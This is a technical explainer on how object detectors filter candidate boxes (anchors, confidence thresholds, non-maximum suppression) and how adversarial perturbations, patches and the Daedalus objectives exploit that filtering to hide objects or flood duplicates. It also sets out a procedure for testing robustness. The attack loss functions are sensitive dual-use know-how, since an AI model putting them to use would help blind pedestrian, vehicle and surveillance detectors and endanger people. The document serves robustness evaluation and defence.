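# Attacks on object detectors through anchors, confidence filtering and non-maximum suppression

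## How a detector filters its candidate boxes

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and giving each one a rectangular box and a class label, such as "car" or "person". Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and mobile robots depend on it. In a modern detector, a neural network proposes thousands of scored candidate boxes, and a short piece of ordinary code then discards nearly all of them. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) divides that code into two steps. The first removes boxes with low confidence scores, and the second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one.

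The filter consists of a few thresholds, a sort and a loop, none of them learned in training, so anyone who can influence its inputs can predict its output. An altered image, or a network tampered with during training, can produce scores and boxes that hide a real object, let duplicates through, or keep the loop running far longer than usual, even though the filter is working exactly as its programmers intended.

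### From anchor to candidate box

YOLO ("you only look once") is a family of single-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in one pass through the network. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists versions 2 to 4 among the models on which researchers commonly test attacks. Version 3 has all the parts that matter here, and an image's path through it is easy to follow.

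The network condenses a 416 by 416 pixel image into three grids with 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, whose cells are 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide respectively. Each cell has three anchors. An anchor is a preset box shape at a fixed position in the image, which the network adjusts to produce a candidate box. This gives (13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 = 10,647 candidate boxes, regardless of what the image shows.

Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, the paper on version 2, chose the anchor shapes by clustering the labelled boxes in the training set and using the cluster centres. Five such anchors matched the labelled objects about as well as nine hand-picked ones. For version 3, the same method gave nine shapes on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The smallest is 10 by 13 pixels and the largest is 373 by 326.

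For each anchor the network outputs four numbers that place the box: *t*ₓ and *t*ᵧ for its centre, and a further pair for its width and height. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, turn them into a box as follows:

$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x \qquad b_y = \sigma(t_y) + c_y$$

$$b_w = p_w e^{t_w} \qquad b_h = p_h e^{t_h}$$

Here $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the column and row of the cell, $p_w$ and $p_h$ are the width and height of the anchor, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the cell is in column 6, row 6 of the coarsest grid (counting from zero) and the anchor is 116 by 90 pixels. If $t_x$ and $t_y$ are both 0, the centre of the box is at 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels, along each axis, which is the middle of the image. If $t_w$ = 0.2 and $t_h$ = −0.1, the box is about 142 by 81 pixels.

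In the formula, σ keeps the centre of a box inside its cell. The exponential does not limit the box's size, so a strongly negative $t_w$ can shrink the width of a large anchor to almost nothing.

The first YOLO proposed only 98 boxes per image. When Redmon and Farhadi introduced anchors in version 2, the detector proposed many more. Accuracy slipped from 69.5 to 69.2 on their benchmark, but recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, rose from 81% to 88%. They accepted the loss because a detector that proposes more boxes has more room to improve. Such a detector also relies more on the filtering that follows. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) described NMS as "not critical" for the original model, where it added two to three percentage points of accuracy, but few people would say the same of a model with 10,647 candidates.

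The number of candidates depends on the image size and on how many boxes each cell may propose.

| Model | Input (pixels) | Grids (cells a side) | Boxes per cell | Candidate boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First YOLO | 448 × 448 | 7 | 2 | 98 |
| YOLOv3 | 416 × 416 | 13, 26, 52 | 3 | 10,647 |
| YOLOv5 | 640 × 640 | 20, 40, 80 | 3 | 25,200 |
| YOLOv8 | 640 × 640 | 20, 40, 80 | 1 | 8,400 |

YOLOv5 produces more candidate boxes than YOLOv3 only because its input resolution is higher. YOLOv3 would also produce 25,200 boxes on a 640-pixel image. YOLOv8 produces a third as many because it is anchor-free, predicting one box directly at each grid position without preset shapes.

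### From objectness to a confidence score

Along with the four numbers that define each box, YOLOv3 outputs an objectness score, its estimate of whether the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. Later code filters and ranks boxes by their confidence score, which is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. For example, a box with an objectness score of 0.9 and a highest class probability of 0.8, for "car", has a confidence score of 0.72.

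One object usually gets several high scores because of how the detector is trained. For each labelled object, YOLOv3 picks the single anchor that overlaps it most and trains that anchor's objectness towards 1. Anchors that hardly touch an object are trained to output 0. Redmon and Farhadi leave out of the loss any anchor that overlaps an object by more than half but isn't the best match. Nothing in training pushes these anchors' scores down, so they often score highly too. Anchors without an assigned object are also not trained on position or class, so on empty background, objectness is the only output that the network has learned to keep low.

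The meaning of the confidence score differs between versions of YOLO. In 2015 Redmon and colleagues defined it as the probability that a box contains an object multiplied by the expected overlap between the predicted and true boxes, so a badly placed box was supposed to score low even when it contained something. YOLOv3 replaced this with a yes-or-no target. Later models from Ultralytics, which maintains YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, dropped the separate objectness score. The filtering code in the company's current documentation takes four coordinates and a list of class scores for each box, and uses the highest class score as the confidence score. A threshold of 0.25 therefore applies to a slightly different measure depending on the version.

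In YOLOv3 to YOLOv5, as Shapira and colleagues describe them, the code applies the confidence threshold twice, first to objectness alone and then to objectness multiplied by the class probability. The first check saves computation without changing which boxes survive, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so the product is never larger than the objectness. The second check can remove boxes that passed the first. For example, a box with objectness 0.5 and a best class probability of 0.45 has a product of 0.225, so it passes the first check and fails the second if the threshold is between 0.225 and 0.5.

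### Overlap and greedy NMS

What survives the threshold is still full of near-copies. To find them, the code measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P, Q) = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap Q)}{\text{area}(P \cup Q)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If one of two identical squares is shifted sideways by a third of its width, their IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, a larger drop than intuition suggests.

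Greedy NMS, the standard version, takes the boxes of one class and proceeds like this:

1. Sort the boxes by confidence score.
2. Move the highest-scoring box to the list of final detections.
3. Compute its IoU with every box that remains, and delete those above the IoU threshold.
4. Go back to step 2 with what is left, until nothing is.

The code then does the same for the next class. "Greedy" means that it never reconsiders: once a box has won a round, it stays, and what it deleted is gone. (Implementations differ on a box that lands exactly on the threshold. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, delete it in their statement of the algorithm, and the Ultralytics code keeps it. This rarely matters except when someone tries to reproduce a result box for box.)

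This example filters five candidate boxes of the same class, with coordinates in pixels. It uses a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU threshold of 0.45, which Shapira and colleagues give as the usual defaults for the YOLO models they tested.

| Box | Left, top, right, bottom | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 200, 200 | 0.90 | kept |
| B | 110, 100, 210, 200 | 0.80 | removed by A (IoU 0.82) |
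| C | 100, 120, 200, 220 | 0.60 | removed by A (IoU 0.67) |
| D | 400, 100, 450, 200 | 0.50 | kept |
| E | 300, 300, 350, 350 | 0.10 | below the confidence threshold |

The detector discards E first, before comparing any boxes. A has the highest score and becomes a detection. A and B overlap in a strip 90 pixels wide and 100 high. That is 9,000 of the 11,000 square pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.82 and the detector discards B. It also discards C, which shares 8,000 of 12,000 square pixels with A, an IoU of 0.67. D doesn't overlap any other box, so it becomes a detection in the second round, and the procedure ends with A and D.

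If A's score in this example fell below 0.25, the detector would still find the object, because NMS would keep B in the first round and remove C, which has an IoU of 0.56 with B. If A's score stayed the same but the IoU threshold were 0.7, NMS would keep C as a duplicate of A. If the network had labelled B "truck" and the others "car", NMS would keep B at any IoU threshold, because it compares boxes only within a class.

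The number of comparisons in non-maximum suppression depends on how much the boxes overlap. When one high-scoring box removes most of its neighbours, few rounds remain. In the worst case, no two boxes overlap enough for either to be removed, so each round removes only the box it selects, and *N* boxes need *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons. For all 10,647 candidates of YOLOv3, that is about 57 million. Shapira and colleagues write that the worst case grows factorially, but this must be a mistake, because the total is the sum of the comparisons in each round, not their product. *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) gives the quadratic figure.

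### Soft-NMS

Greedy NMS is known to delete correct boxes when two objects stand close together, because the box on the second object may overlap the box on the first by more than the threshold. Bodla and colleagues illustrate this with two horses, one partly in front of the other, which the detector finds with scores of 0.95 and 0.80. A higher threshold would keep the second horse's box, but it would also keep more duplicate boxes elsewhere.

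Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes and deletes none of them for overlap. Bodla and colleagues tried two rules. In the linear rule a box above the IoU threshold has its score multiplied by (1 − IoU). The Gaussian rule has no threshold and multiplies every remaining score by

$$e^{-\mathrm{IoU}^2/\sigma}$$

where σ is now a constant that sets how quickly the penalty grows (it has nothing to do with the logistic function above). The rest of the loop stays the same, and so does its quadratic cost.

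Applied to the five boxes, the linear rule cuts B from 0.80 to 0.15 and C from 0.60 to 0.20 in the first round. A display threshold of 0.25 would then leave A and D, as before. The Gaussian rule with σ = 0.5 reduces C to 0.247, just below the score at which it would appear as a duplicate. On COCO, soft-NMS raised average precision by 1.3 points for R-FCN and 1.1 for Faster R-CNN, with one changed line of code and no retraining. The gain comes from keeping boxes that greedy NMS would have deleted, so soft-NMS needs a cut-off on the reduced scores, or the duplicates stay in the output at lower ranks.

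### The order of the settings

A deployed detector wraps NMS in further limits, and their order decides what each of them can achieve. The Ultralytics function that filters predictions works through one image like this:

1. **Confidence threshold.** It keeps candidates whose highest class score exceeds 0.25. If the user has asked for certain classes only, it drops the others here.
2. **`max_nms`.** If more than 30,000 boxes remain, it keeps the 30,000 with the highest scores. This is an admission cap, a limit on what may enter a processing step.
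3. **NMS.** To avoid a separate run for each class, the code shifts every box by 7,680 pixels times its class number. Boxes of different classes then lie too far apart to overlap, and a single run handles them all. An option switches the shift off, after which a "car" can remove a "truck".
4. **`max_det`.** It keeps the 300 highest-scoring survivors. This is an emission cap, a limit on what may leave.

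The default admission cap of 30,000 boxes has no effect at the usual image size. A 640-pixel image yields only 8,400 or 25,200 candidates, so NMS may have to process every one. The cap takes effect only with larger images, or with an option that enters a box once for each class above the threshold. The emission cap of 300 boxes does take effect, but only after NMS has finished, so it doesn't reduce the work NMS does. It can also remove real detections if 300 false ones outrank them.

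The code also has a time limit of two seconds plus 0.05 seconds for each image in the batch. It checks the limit after finishing each image and, if the time has run out, logs a warning and leaves the loop. The remaining images keep the empty result lists they started with. Downstream software that ignores the log cannot distinguish these images from empty scenes.

An integrator can change all of these defaults. The IoU threshold is a named constant elsewhere in the code, so anyone assessing a particular detector should read the value from the installed version rather than assume it is 0.45.

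### Two-stage and NMS-free detectors

Two-stage detectors filter their boxes twice. The best-known one, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), added a region proposal network (RPN), a small network that scores anchors for objectness only. It scores nine anchors at each of roughly 2,400 positions, or about 21,600 in all. In the version that Bodla and colleagues describe, the detector takes the best 6,000 or so anchors, adjusts their coordinates and runs NMS on them. Ren and colleagues report good accuracy with just 300 of the resulting regions per image. The second stage then classifies each region and refines its box. Several regions often converge on the same object, so the detector runs NMS again, this time separately for each class. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) gives the same account of the two rounds. An object must get through both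 rounds, and one that the RPN misses never reaches the classifier.

NMS-free detectors learn to give one box per object, so there are no duplicates to remove. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) distinguishes two designs. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 keep the dense grid, with 8,400 positions for a 640-pixel image, but their training rewards only one position for each object. RT-DETR replaces the grid with 300 slots, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, fills each slot with one box. During training, an algorithm matches every real object to exactly one slot. Both designs keep the confidence threshold. For these models, the Ultralytics function skips NMS and applies only the threshold, the choice of classes and the cap of 300, which removes NMS as a point of exposure but leaves the other steps exposed.

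### Terms and measures for attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that someone has computed to make the detector fail. Nguyen and colleagues write the general problem as a search for the perturbation δ that minimises an adversarial loss, a formula that is small when the attacker gets what they want:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{adv}(x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x + \delta, x) < \epsilon$$

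Here *x* is the clean image, *y* its correct labels (or false ones that the attacker wants), *d* a measure of how much the altered image differs from the original, and ε the budget. Gu and colleagues, for example, use a budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value of a pixel change by at most eight of its 256 levels. A person would find this hard to notice. Other attacks confine the change to a patch but don't limit how conspicuous it is, which suits stickers and printed posters. Most perturbations work on one image, but a universal perturbation works on many, so an attacker can compute it in advance and add it to a live video stream.

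Attacks usually search for pixel changes by following gradients, which measure how the network's outputs respond to each pixel. The sorting and deleting steps in NMS provide no useful gradient. Attacks on the filter therefore target the confidence scores and box sizes it takes as input, using a loss that accounts for how the filter's fixed rules will process them.

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants during training, for instance by slipping altered images into the training data, so the attacker needs no such search at the moment of attack. The behaviour appears only when the scene contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern or object. Without the trigger, the detector performs normally and passes ordinary accuracy tests.

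The success of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's structure, weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the results. Black-box attackers often compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. This is more likely to work on detectors than it might seem, because many projects use the same few models. Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub and found that 1,561 of them used one of just seven models, many with the same downloadable weights. A team that fine-tunes a public YOLO is therefore unlikely to get much protection from keeping its model secret.

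The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, the evaluator ranks all detections by score and counts each as correct if its IoU with a labelled object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Average precision summarises how precision (the share of detections that are correct) changes as recall increases down the ranking, and mAP is the mean over classes. The COCO version also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Nguyen and colleagues warn that definitions differ between papers, so a 20-point drop in one may not be comparable to a 20-point drop in another.

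mAP can fail to reflect the effects of attacks on filtering. Redmon and Farhadi complained in 2018 that it depends only on the order of detections within each class. Even hundreds of false boxes leave it unchanged if they all rank below every true detection. Evaluators also tend to keep detections with very low scores, so if an attack lowers an object's score from 0.90 to 0.20, the object may still count as found in the mAP, even though a system with a threshold of 0.25 would discard it. Tests of a deployed detector therefore have to use its deployment thresholds.

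Attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is a more direct measure. For backdoors, testers report it for images with the trigger, next to the mAP on clean images. The rate depends on how the tester defines the goal. Nguyen and colleagues cite work on hiding objects that counts an image as a success only if every box in it disappears. If a perturbation takes A, B and C below 0.25 and leaves D unchanged, the attack fails by that rule, but it succeeds if the goal was only to hide the object under A.

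## Testing whether an object can be hidden

To hide an object, an attacker has to push the score of every candidate box that covers it below the confidence threshold. If only the best box falls below it, greedy NMS keeps the next best one. In the five-box example, A, B and C cover the same object. The table gives their scores under three hypothetical perturbations and shows which box, if any, is kept for the object at each of two confidence thresholds.

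| Perturbation | A | B | C | Output at 0.25 | Output at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A | A |
| Lowers A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B | B |
| Lowers A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | C | C |
| Lowers all three | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | none | A |

When only C is left, the box sits 20 pixels too low, but most systems would act on it the same way. The object disappears only in the last row at the higher threshold.

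If *K* is the set of candidates that cover the object, $s_i$ their confidence scores and *T* the confidence threshold, the condition for hiding it is

$$\max_{i \in K} s_i < T$$

NMS does not appear in this condition because it cannot empty a spot by itself. Whenever it deletes a box, it has already kept a higher-scoring one there. (The option that lets classes compete is an exception, because the box it keeps may have the wrong class.)

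### Anchors as a list of targets

The set of candidates is the same for every image, so an attacker who has the model's configuration file can work out in advance which ones to suppress. YOLOv3 keeps the centre of each box inside its own cell, and a box centred outside an object cannot have an IoU above 0.5 with it. An object of 100 by 100 pixels covers about 205 cells across the three grids. Each cell has three anchors, so about 615 of the 10,647 candidates can detect the object with an IoU above 0.5.

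Suppressing hundreds of boxes is easier than it would be if the boxes were independent. The three candidates in a cell come from the same features, and neighbouring cells respond to largely the same pixels, so a change that lowers one score usually lowers others too. Anchor-free detectors also have a fixed list of candidates, made up of grid positions.

### Lowering the highest score

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed patch, about 40 cm square, that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2. Their main objective was to lower the highest objectness score in the image:

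$$L_{obj} = \max_i \hat{C}_i$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of candidate *i*. They added two smaller terms, one favouring colours that a printer can reproduce and one favouring smooth transitions between pixels. During the search they also rotated, rescaled and brightened the patch at random, so that it would not depend on one exact view.

This objective comes close to the condition for hiding. The confidence score never exceeds the objectness, so if the highest objectness in the image is below *T*, no box passes the filter. The attacker doesn't need to know which candidates belong to which object. The weakness is that only one candidate guides each step. Suppose the five scores in the example are objectness scores. The search lowers A until it falls below B, then lowers B, and so on. Once A, B and C are just under 0.50, D has the highest score. If D is a parked car far from the patch,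 the search can make no further progress on that image, even though A, B and C are still well above 0.25.

Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the objective on the INRIA dataset, a collection of outdoor photographs of people. They measured recall at a threshold of 0.4 and included a patch of random noise as a control.

| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
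| Lowers the class score only | 77.58 |
| Lowers objectness times class score | 39.31 |
| Lowers objectness only | 26.46 |

The class score was a poor target because lowering the "person" score tends to raise the score of another class, so the detector keeps the box under the wrong label. One patch trained on the product resembled a teddy bear, which is a COCO class. The noise patch alone caused a drop of almost 13 points, so some of every patch's effect comes from covering part of the body.

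Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so the result without a patch is automatically 100%. The table measures how many of the detector's original detections the patch removes, not how many real people the detector misses. Thys and colleagues also filmed printed patches and found that these worked "quite well", but gave no success rate for the footage. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

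### Lowering all the scores

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, took a different approach in their vanishing attack. They used the detector's own training loss, but told it that the image contains no objects. The terms for position and class apply only to candidates with an assigned object, so they drop out. This leaves the term that trains objectness towards 0, summed over all *S* candidates:

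$$L_{vanish} = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{S} -\log(1 - \hat{C}_i)$$

where λ is a fixed weight. For the five boxes, with λ = 1, A contributes 2.30, B 1.61, C 0.92, D 0.69 and E 0.11. All of them guide the search at once, the strongest ones most, so B cannot simply take over when A falls.

However, the search spends part of its effort on boxes that don't matter, such as E, which is already below the threshold. Ten thousand background boxes with an objectness of 0.0001 together add about 1.0 to the sum, more than C does. The sum also covers the whole image, so it suits an attacker who wants an empty scene better than one who wants to hide one car and leave the rest of the traffic visible to the detector.

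Chow and colleagues altered the whole image over ten steps, changing each colour value by a total of at most 0.031 of its range, or about eight levels. They tested YOLOv3 and SSD, another single-stage detector with anchors, on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs with 20 object classes.

| Detector and data | Clean mAP (%) | Perturbation made for each image | One universal perturbation |
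|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 12.73 |

The universal perturbation is weaker than one made for a single image, but much faster to use. For the MobileNet version, it took eight hours to compute in advance, and adding it to an image then took about a millisecond. Making a perturbation for a single image took 0.37 seconds, which is too slow for most live video.

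These figures don't show that the sum is a stronger objective than the maximum. Thys and colleagues could change only a patch, which had to survive printing, while Chow and colleagues could alter every pixel of a digital image. The two groups also reported different measures.

### Measurements on newer detectors

Both attacks are early results on detectors that have since had many successors. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested patches on current models. For models with a fixed set of classes, they still trained the patches to lower the highest score, here the confidence for "person". They trained a separate square patch for each model, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box, and tested it on 331 held-out images with one person each, at a threshold of 0.5. They counted an image only if the model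 still found the person with a plain grey square of the same size in place of the patch.

The patch made YOLO11s fail on 78.3% of these images, YOLO26s on 65.3% and RT-DETRv2 on 61.9%. In most failures, the model gave no box for a person (72.8%, 62.2% and 53.5% of the images). In the rest, it gave a box that matched neither the person nor the patch. YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 do not need NMS, so removing NMS does not prevent these failures.

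A tester who tries a well-known patch on a new model and sees no effect has learned very little about whether the model can be attacked. In the same test, 41 of the 331 images were photographs of people in shirts printed with patches that other researchers had optimised against older detectors. All three models found all of these people. With a new patch made for the model under test, YOLO11s and YOLO26s failed on every photograph that had passed the grey-square control. Liang and colleagues had full access to the models and added the patches digitally, so their rates probably overstate how well a printed patch would work in front of a camera.

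The failure rate also depends on the footage. On 999 street images from Waymo's vehicles, none of which were used to train the patches, it rose to 86.1% for YOLO11s but fell to 38.7% for YOLO26s.

The attack's objective has to match the model's outputs. YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses the class confidences of its two output branches instead. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this dependence by working from the final outputs. For each object, it selects the boxes that fit best, raises their "background" score and pulls them towards a corner of the image. On COCO, this cut the mAP of nine detectors at an IoU of 0.5 from 48–61% to 0.27–5.49%. These figures don't show how often the objects disappeared, since displaced boxes also lower mAP.

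### How the threshold changes the result

An object hidden at one confidence threshold is also hidden at every higher one, so measured success can only stay the same or rise as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold removes only the lowest-scoring boxes, and greedy NMS never deletes a box because of a lower-scoring one. The output at a threshold of 0.5 is therefore always a subset of the output at 0.25.

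*CDUPatch* (2025) attacks vehicle detectors that use visible and infrared images. It finds that success on YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 increases as the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and interprets this as greater effectiveness under stricter settings. But when success is measured by counting missing boxes, it can't fall as the threshold rises. The lower end of the curve is the informative part, because objects are hardest to hide there.

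In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Phuc, Vuong and colleagues (2025) attacked YOLOv8 at different confidence thresholds. To reach the same 97% success rate, all five model sizes needed a more visible perturbation at a threshold of 0.25 than at 0.50 or 0.75. In one example, the detector returned no boxes at 0.50 but still returned some inaccurate ones at 0.25. A lower threshold therefore makes objects harder to hide, but it also produces more false detections.

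*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) argues that high attack success at a confidence threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 is often fragile and can collapse when the threshold is lowered slightly, so it plots success over the full range of thresholds. *DisPatch* (2025), a paper on defences, uses an extreme threshold in its test with printed patches. It counts a person as hidden if no matching box scores above 0.9, on the grounds that everyone in the footage is clearly visible. A person detected at 0.85 therefore counts as hidden, though a system with a threshold of 0.25 would report them.

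mAP has the opposite problem. *Fluently Lying* (2026) counts detections at 0.25 but follows the COCO practice of computing mAP from 0.001 upwards. Suppose ten images each show one person, whom the detector finds at 0.90 with no false boxes. If a perturbation pushes every score to 0.20 and adds nothing else, all ten detections still rank above any error and mAP stays at 100%. Recall at 0.25 falls from 100% to 0.

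*Fluently Lying* proposes measuring this gap as the percentage of mAP lost, relative to the clean value, minus the percentage of detections lost. In the ten-image example, the result is 0 − 100 = −100. In one of the paper's tests it was +63, meaning the detector kept producing boxes after losing most of its accuracy. A tester needs both mAP and a box count, because the box count alone would not show this failure and mAP alone would not show the ten hidden people.

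### A test procedure

Someone testing a deployed detector can proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the settings.** Take the input size, confidence threshold, IoU threshold, choice of classes and caps from the installed version, and leave them unchanged for every image set except in the sweep of step 4.
2. **Choose the images.** Use footage from the place of deployment, with labels drawn by people. For a patch or universal perturbation, keep the images that shape it separate from those that measure it.
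3. **Prepare three versions of each test image.** One is clean, one carries the perturbation, and one carries random noise of the same size. For a patch, add a fourth version with a plain grey square.
4. **Sweep the confidence threshold.** Measure recall from about 0.05 to 0.9 on every version, counting an object as found if a box of the right class has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it.
5. **Report the deployed threshold first.** Give the recall of every version at that threshold, then the curves, then mAP.

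With greedy NMS, the sweep needs only one run per version. The tester runs the detector at the lowest confidence threshold, saves the output and then removes the boxes that score below each higher threshold, which gives the same results as separate runs. A low threshold lets more boxes into NMS, so the tester should check that the Ultralytics time limit hasn't left any images with empty results.

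The random noise used as a control has to match the perturbation in strength. Many attacks change most pixels by the full budget. If the budget is 8 levels, noise drawn uniformly between −8 and +8 is weaker, with a root-mean-square size of about 58% of the maximum. Noise that randomly changes each pixel by exactly −8 or +8 is a fairer control.

Controls can lead to quite different conclusions about how much of a patch's effect comes from covering the object. In tests by Thys and colleagues, random noise lowered recall by 13 points. In *CDUPatch*, plain coloured patches left the vehicles detected with high confidence, while the optimised patch succeeded in 71.5% of visible and 75.6% of infrared tests, so covering the vehicle explains little of that effect.

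The grey square also allows a more careful calculation that excludes images where covering the body is enough to hide the person. Suppose a detector finds the person in 85 of 100 images with the grey square, and in 30 of those 85 with the adversarial patch. Liang and colleagues would report 55 failures out of 85, or 65%.

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) uses a similar procedure on object detectors that find drone signals in images of the radio spectrum. It fixes the threshold at 0.4, counts a signal as missed if no box with an IoU of at least 0.5 remains after thresholding and NMS, and tests random noise for comparison with the attack.

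### Signs of a misleading result

Missed objects and false alarms both lower mAP, but only missed objects are hidden, so a result given only in mAP deserves caution. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports mAP below 45% for every detector it attacks. Its example images, in which the boxes disappear, show that hiding can happen, but not how often. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which uses radar images, reports misses and false alarms separately as well as mAP. Its patch makes the detector miss 41% of objects and produce about one false alarm per image.

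The usual attack success rate can also overstate how well an attack hides objects, because it counts an object as lost when no box reaches an IoU of 0.5. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show pedestrians whose single box has broken into several smaller ones or shrunk to the upper body. mAP falls almost to zero in these images, but a car would still brake. They trace this to attacks that lower scores regardless of the boxes' positions. When the well-placed boxes fall below the threshold, the detector can output a worse-placed box with a moderate score, as happens with C in the five-box example.

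A stricter measure counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them, and an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. One test used T-SEA, an earlier patch method, with a patch trained on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3. By the usual measure, the patch hid 52% of people, but by the stricter measure it succeeded in only 36% of images.

The stricter measure also has weaknesses. In a crowd, a neighbour's box can touch a person whom the detector has missed. An image with ten people also gives the attack ten chances to succeed, so the stricter measure gives the higher rate in some of Cao and colleagues' tests. A tester can avoid both problems by counting people instead of images and reporting missing and displaced boxes separately.

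A perfect score on clean images is also a reason to check how the test was set up. Thys and colleagues got theirs by treating the detector's own output as the truth. The paper on Fourier shapes got its 100% by selecting the roughly 120 pedestrians that the detector scored highest. Such people are probably harder to hide than average, so this selection may understate the risk to someone small or half in shadow, whose score is already close to the threshold.

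Finally, a low success rate may mean only that the search was too short. Phuc and colleagues removed all detections from an image of separate objects in 90 iterations at a threshold of 0.50, but an image in which an orange's box lay inside a person's took about 580. They considered 120 iterations a good compromise for general use, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded the second image as safe. Before trusting a low rate, the tester should run the search until more iterations stop helping, and repeat it with an objective that uses the scores the model filters on. Even then, the rate describes only the attacks the tester tried, whereas a certificate covers every attack within a stated limit.

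## Testing whether duplicate removal can be defeated

An attack on duplicate removal tries to get as many boxes as possible through the filter, which is the reverse of hiding an object. The best-known one is Daedalus, by Wang and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues class such attacks as object fabrication, which covers both redundant boxes on a real object and phantom boxes, which have high scores where there is no object. A tester should count the two separately, because NMS is designed to remove duplicates and can do little about a phantom box that stands alone.

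### What a duplicate needs to survive

A candidate box gets through greedy NMS if its score reaches the confidence threshold *T* and its IoU with every higher-scoring box of its class that NMS has kept stays within the IoU threshold *N*:

$$s_i \ge T \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_k) \le N \ \text{ for every kept } b_k \text{ with } s_k > s_i$$

Only a box that NMS keeps can delete other boxes, so the effect of changing a single box is hard to predict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Overload* that a box altered to escape deletion may delete its neighbours in later rounds.

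In the five-box example, A, B and C all pass the confidence threshold, so only their overlap can cause non-maximum suppression to remove any of them. Suppose a perturbation leaves their scores unchanged but shrinks each box about its centre. For two equal squares of side *w*, one shifted sideways or downwards by *d*, the IoU is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). B's centre is 10 pixels to the right of A's, and C's is 20 pixels below A's.

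| Side of A, B and C (pixels) | IoU of A and B | IoU of A and C | Output at *N* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.67 | A, D |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | A, C, D |
| 26 | 0.44 | 0.13 | A, B, C, D |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

The boxes no longer overlap at 10 pixels, but all three already survive at 26. None of the surviving boxes is much use. If the object fills A's original box, a 10-pixel box inside it has an IoU of 0.01 with the object. The detector now reports three objects instead of one and has lost the correct box.

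### The three Daedalus objectives

Wang and colleagues wrote three loss functions for the attack. For a single class, with $s_i$ as the confidence score of box *i*, $a_i$ as its share of the image area and $d_{ij}$ as the distance between the centres of boxes *i* and *j*, they are:

$$f_1 = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\left[(s_i - 1)^2 + \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\ \mathrm{IoU}_{ij}\right]$$

$$f_2 = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\left[(s_i - 1)^2 + a_i^2 + \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{1}{d_{ij}^2}\right]$$

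$$f_3 = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\left[(s_i - 1)^2 + a_i^2\right]$$

The first term is the same in all three functions and pushes every confidence score towards 1, so that the boxes pass the confidence threshold. The other terms reduce overlap. $f_1$ directly lowers the IoU of every pair of boxes. $f_2$ shrinks the boxes and moves their centres apart. $f_3$ only shrinks them, on the reasoning that boxes stop overlapping once they are small enough.

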